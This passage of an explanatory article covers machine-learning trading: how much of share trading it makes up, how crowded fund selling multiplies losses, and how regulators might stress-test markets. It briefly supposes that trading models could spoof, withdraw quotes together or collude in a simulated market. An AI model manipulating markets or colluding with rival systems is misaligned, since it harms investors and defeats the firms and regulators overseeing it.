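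Anand and colleagues, by contrast, write that trading based on machine learning already makes up 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, and credit the figure to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a 2025 report by Foucault, Gambacorta, Jiang and Vives. They don't explain how the figure separates learned models from programs with fixed rules. Estimates for all algorithmic trading in American shares have long been about this high, so the figure may well include both.

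The answer also depends on what counts as "based on machine learning". A program might use a learned forecast of trading volume but follow fixed rules for everything else. The 60–70% figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of trades that learned models decide.

### Why each firm's tests are not enough

FMSB's example of two learning programs that trade corporate bonds includes risks besides spoofing. One program might treat a price move that it caused as a useful signal and trade even faster. Or both might withdraw their quotes at once in response to the same event. FMSB argues that firms' existing validation and monitoring address such problems. That is reasonable for the first problem, because a firm knows its own orders. But a firm can't test for a joint withdrawal without knowing how its rival's program behaves.

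A group of funds can be dangerous even if each one seems safe. Suppose a fund responds to each 1% loss in its portfolio by selling enough to cause a further loss of 0.04%. By itself, the fund turns an initial loss of 4% into 4/(1 − 0.04), or about 4.2%, which most validators would accept. If 20 such funds own the same shares, each loss of 1% causes a further 0.8%, and the initial 4% grows to 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20%. With 25 funds, each round of selling causes as much loss as the one before, and only outside buyers can stop the fall.

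A backtest may miss this too. If only five funds followed the strategy during the last crisis, the same shock would have grown to just 5%. The number of rivals has changed since then, and no firm can observe it directly.

A regulator could run a market-wide stress test to find such crowded positions:

1. Firms confidentially report their positions, their borrowing and their rules for cutting risk.
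2. The regulator assumes a shock, such as a large fund that has to sell everything within two days.
3. It estimates how far prices would move, how much each firm would lose and which firms would then have to sell.
4. It adds those sales to the first ones and repeats the calculation until the selling stops.

The Bank of England did something similar in 2023 and 2024, when it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same shock. A fund that trades by written rules can answer that question, but a fund that uses a learned model may not know what the model would do. To find out, the regulator would need firms to let it run copies of their models together in a simulated market. The simulation might show the models withdrawing together or, if it ran long enough, colluding. But firms would worry about leaks, and the results would become outdated as they retrained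 their models.

The estimated losses would also be very uncertain. In the example with 20 funds, the final loss doubles from 20% to 40% if each fund's selling causes a further loss of 0.045% instead of 0.04%. Regulators should test a range of values and look for positions where a small change greatly increases the losses. They could then require funds to borrow less against those positions before a crisis, whereas a circuit breaker only pauses the selling after it has begun.
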